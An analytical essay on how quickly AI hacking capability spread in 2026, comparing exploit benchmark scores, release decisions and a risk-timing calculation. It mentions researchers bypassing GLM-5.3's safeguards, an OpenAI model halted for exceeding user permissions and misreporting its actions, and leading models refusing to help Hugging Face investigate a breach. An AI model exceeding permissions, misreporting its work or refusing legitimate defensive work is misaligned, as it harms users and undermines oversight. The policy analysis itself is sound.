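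Open models were far behind closed ones at hacking at the start of the summer. In July, US and UK government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, where the most serious result is running code of the model's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 did not manage this in any task, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Then on 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at hacking.

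| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 57.2% (CAISI) |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% (CAISI) |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights | 21.4% (CAISI) |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Security partners first, then anyone | 54.4% (Z.AI) |

The scores come from two testers. Z.AI's figure for GLM-5.2 was 3 points higher than CAISI's, so its figure for GLM-5.3 may also be slightly too high. Even so, within four to five months an open model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic reached much the same conclusion after testing GLM-5.3 itself. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in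 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading models at finding flaws, but not at building or carrying out attacks. Z.AI's CyberGym score of 84.5% was just above those of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, those two scored 78.0% and 76.5%, far ahead of GLM-5.3. Mythos 5 also completed 247 tasks in a six-hour test of attack building, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks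 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for any open model, though the leading closed models were still ahead. An attacker could therefore substitute GLM-5.3 for Mythos 5 to find a flaw, but not to run a whole operation.

Google restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public for the time being and offered it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google still saw value in restricting its own model even though a strong open model existed.

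That same week, OpenAI halted the release of a new model because it had problems staying within the task and permissions a user had given it and accurately reporting what it had done. These faults would cause accidents rather than help attackers, so rivals' models were irrelevant to the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared the choice to a carmaker deciding whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

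### Rivals as a reason to release

None of these developers appears to have defended a release by saying that a rival already offered the same hacking ability. Z.AI came fairly close by publishing its scores alongside those of closed competitors, but it argued that open models help defenders. It wrote that the world "must also have an open shield" (quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the weights.

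When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed hacking-related material from the model's training and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

How strict this rule is depends on which models count towards the "absolute frontier". If closed models count, Moonshot could publish weights far more dangerous than any already available, as long as they were less capable than a model that Anthropic or Google gives only to approved users. If only open models count, K3.1 Pro itself may have been close to breaking the rule, since early benchmark results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. The word "absolute" favours the first reading, which provides much less protection.

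Anthropic, by contrast, expected other models to catch up and treated this as a reason to wait. If the only aim is to keep the ability from attackers, waiting is less valuable when other models will catch up soon. But a short lag also makes it more urgent for defenders to start repairs early, and Anthropic could let them do so without a public release.

### A timing calculation

An illustrative calculation shows how the lag affects marginal risk. Suppose that once a capability is accessible to the public, it carries a 0.5% chance of disaster each month, and that additional models with the same capability don't change this. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* months is

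1 − 0.995ⁿ

A developer that releases the capability 12 months before anyone else therefore adds about a 6% chance of disaster during those months, while a 3-month lead adds about 1.5%. The lags of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking would put the figure between 2.0% and 3.4%, so the choice of tests could nearly double the reported risk.

The rapid spread of capabilities makes each release look safer without making the public safer. The table shows the chance of disaster over the two years after the first developer is ready to release.

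| How soon others release | Risk if the first developer releases at once | Risk if it never releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.3% | 5.8% | 5.5 points |
| 6 months | 11.3% | 8.6% | 2.7 points |
| 3 months | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.3 points |

(The difference in the top row is slightly below 6 points because a world that avoids disaster in the first year could still have one in the second.)

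When other developers follow in 3 months instead of 12, the first developer's share of the risk falls by about three-quarters. But the risk that remains if it withholds its model rises from 5.8% to 10.0%, because the capability becomes accessible nine months sooner.

The calculation treats other developers' timing as fixed, although a release can speed them up. Suppose a closed model with good safeguards carries a monthly risk of 0.1%, and an open equivalent with a monthly risk of 0.5% would otherwise arrive a year later. Releasing the closed model then seems to add 1.2% over that year. If rivals learn enough from it to publish the open equivalent four months early, the added risk is 2.8%, and more than half of that comes from the earlier open release.

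It also treats the monthly risk as constant, even though defenders can reduce it. In the two-year example, withholding the capability for four months cuts the total risk from 11.3% to 9.5%. If defenders use those months to halve the risk in every later month, the total falls to 4.9%, and most of the benefit comes from their repairs rather than the delay itself. This comparison overstates the gain somewhat, because defenders would also respond to an immediate release, probably in a hurry. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the damage from a public release of Mythos for this reason.

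The monthly risk of 0.5% is a guess. Suppose the true figure is 2%. A developer that notices after three months can withdraw a closed model, having exposed people to a 5.9% chance of disaster. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, and the chance over a year is 21.5%. The same estimate should therefore justify a closed release more easily than an open one.

### What defenders did with the head start

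Defenders had four to five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of a comparable open model. In that time they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software through Project Glasswing, according to Anthropic. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The security company Palo Alto reported that in three weeks it found a year's worth of ways to break into systems.

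Those are large gains, although finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* described the programme as buying time without solving the problem of diffusion, and noted that Anthropic itself said securing critical infrastructure might take years. Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, which reduces both the benefit of Anthropic's limited release and the danger that a public one would have posed.

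The head start also went to a small group. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that the restrictions kept the best model from defenders just as Z.AI was giving attackers one that was nearly as good. He expected criminals to build a market in hosted open models, so that their customers would not need servers or technical skill. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, and it used the open GLM-5.2 instead.

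It is fair to criticize restrictions that leave out too many defenders, but that criticism supports wider vetted access more than it supports releasing everything. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, replied in the same article that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In August, Axios reported that researchers had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

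The best test of how long a head start lasts was run on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the browser's security fixes in its open code before users receive them, and a fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. The model broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards interfered. Anyone who visited a web page carrying the attack could lose files from their computer, and possibly passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing.

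Firefox was one of the products that had benefited most from Mythos. That work may well have made these attacks harder, since GLM-5.3 had to combine several flaws, including an unpublished one, and the same approach failed against Google's Chrome after similar spending. But it did not protect Firefox from flaws that Mozilla was still fixing.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may still be too slow when an attacker needs two days. With early access to a strong model, software makers can clear a backlog of old flaws, but the gap between weekly updates remains, and the additional fixes may give attackers more clues.
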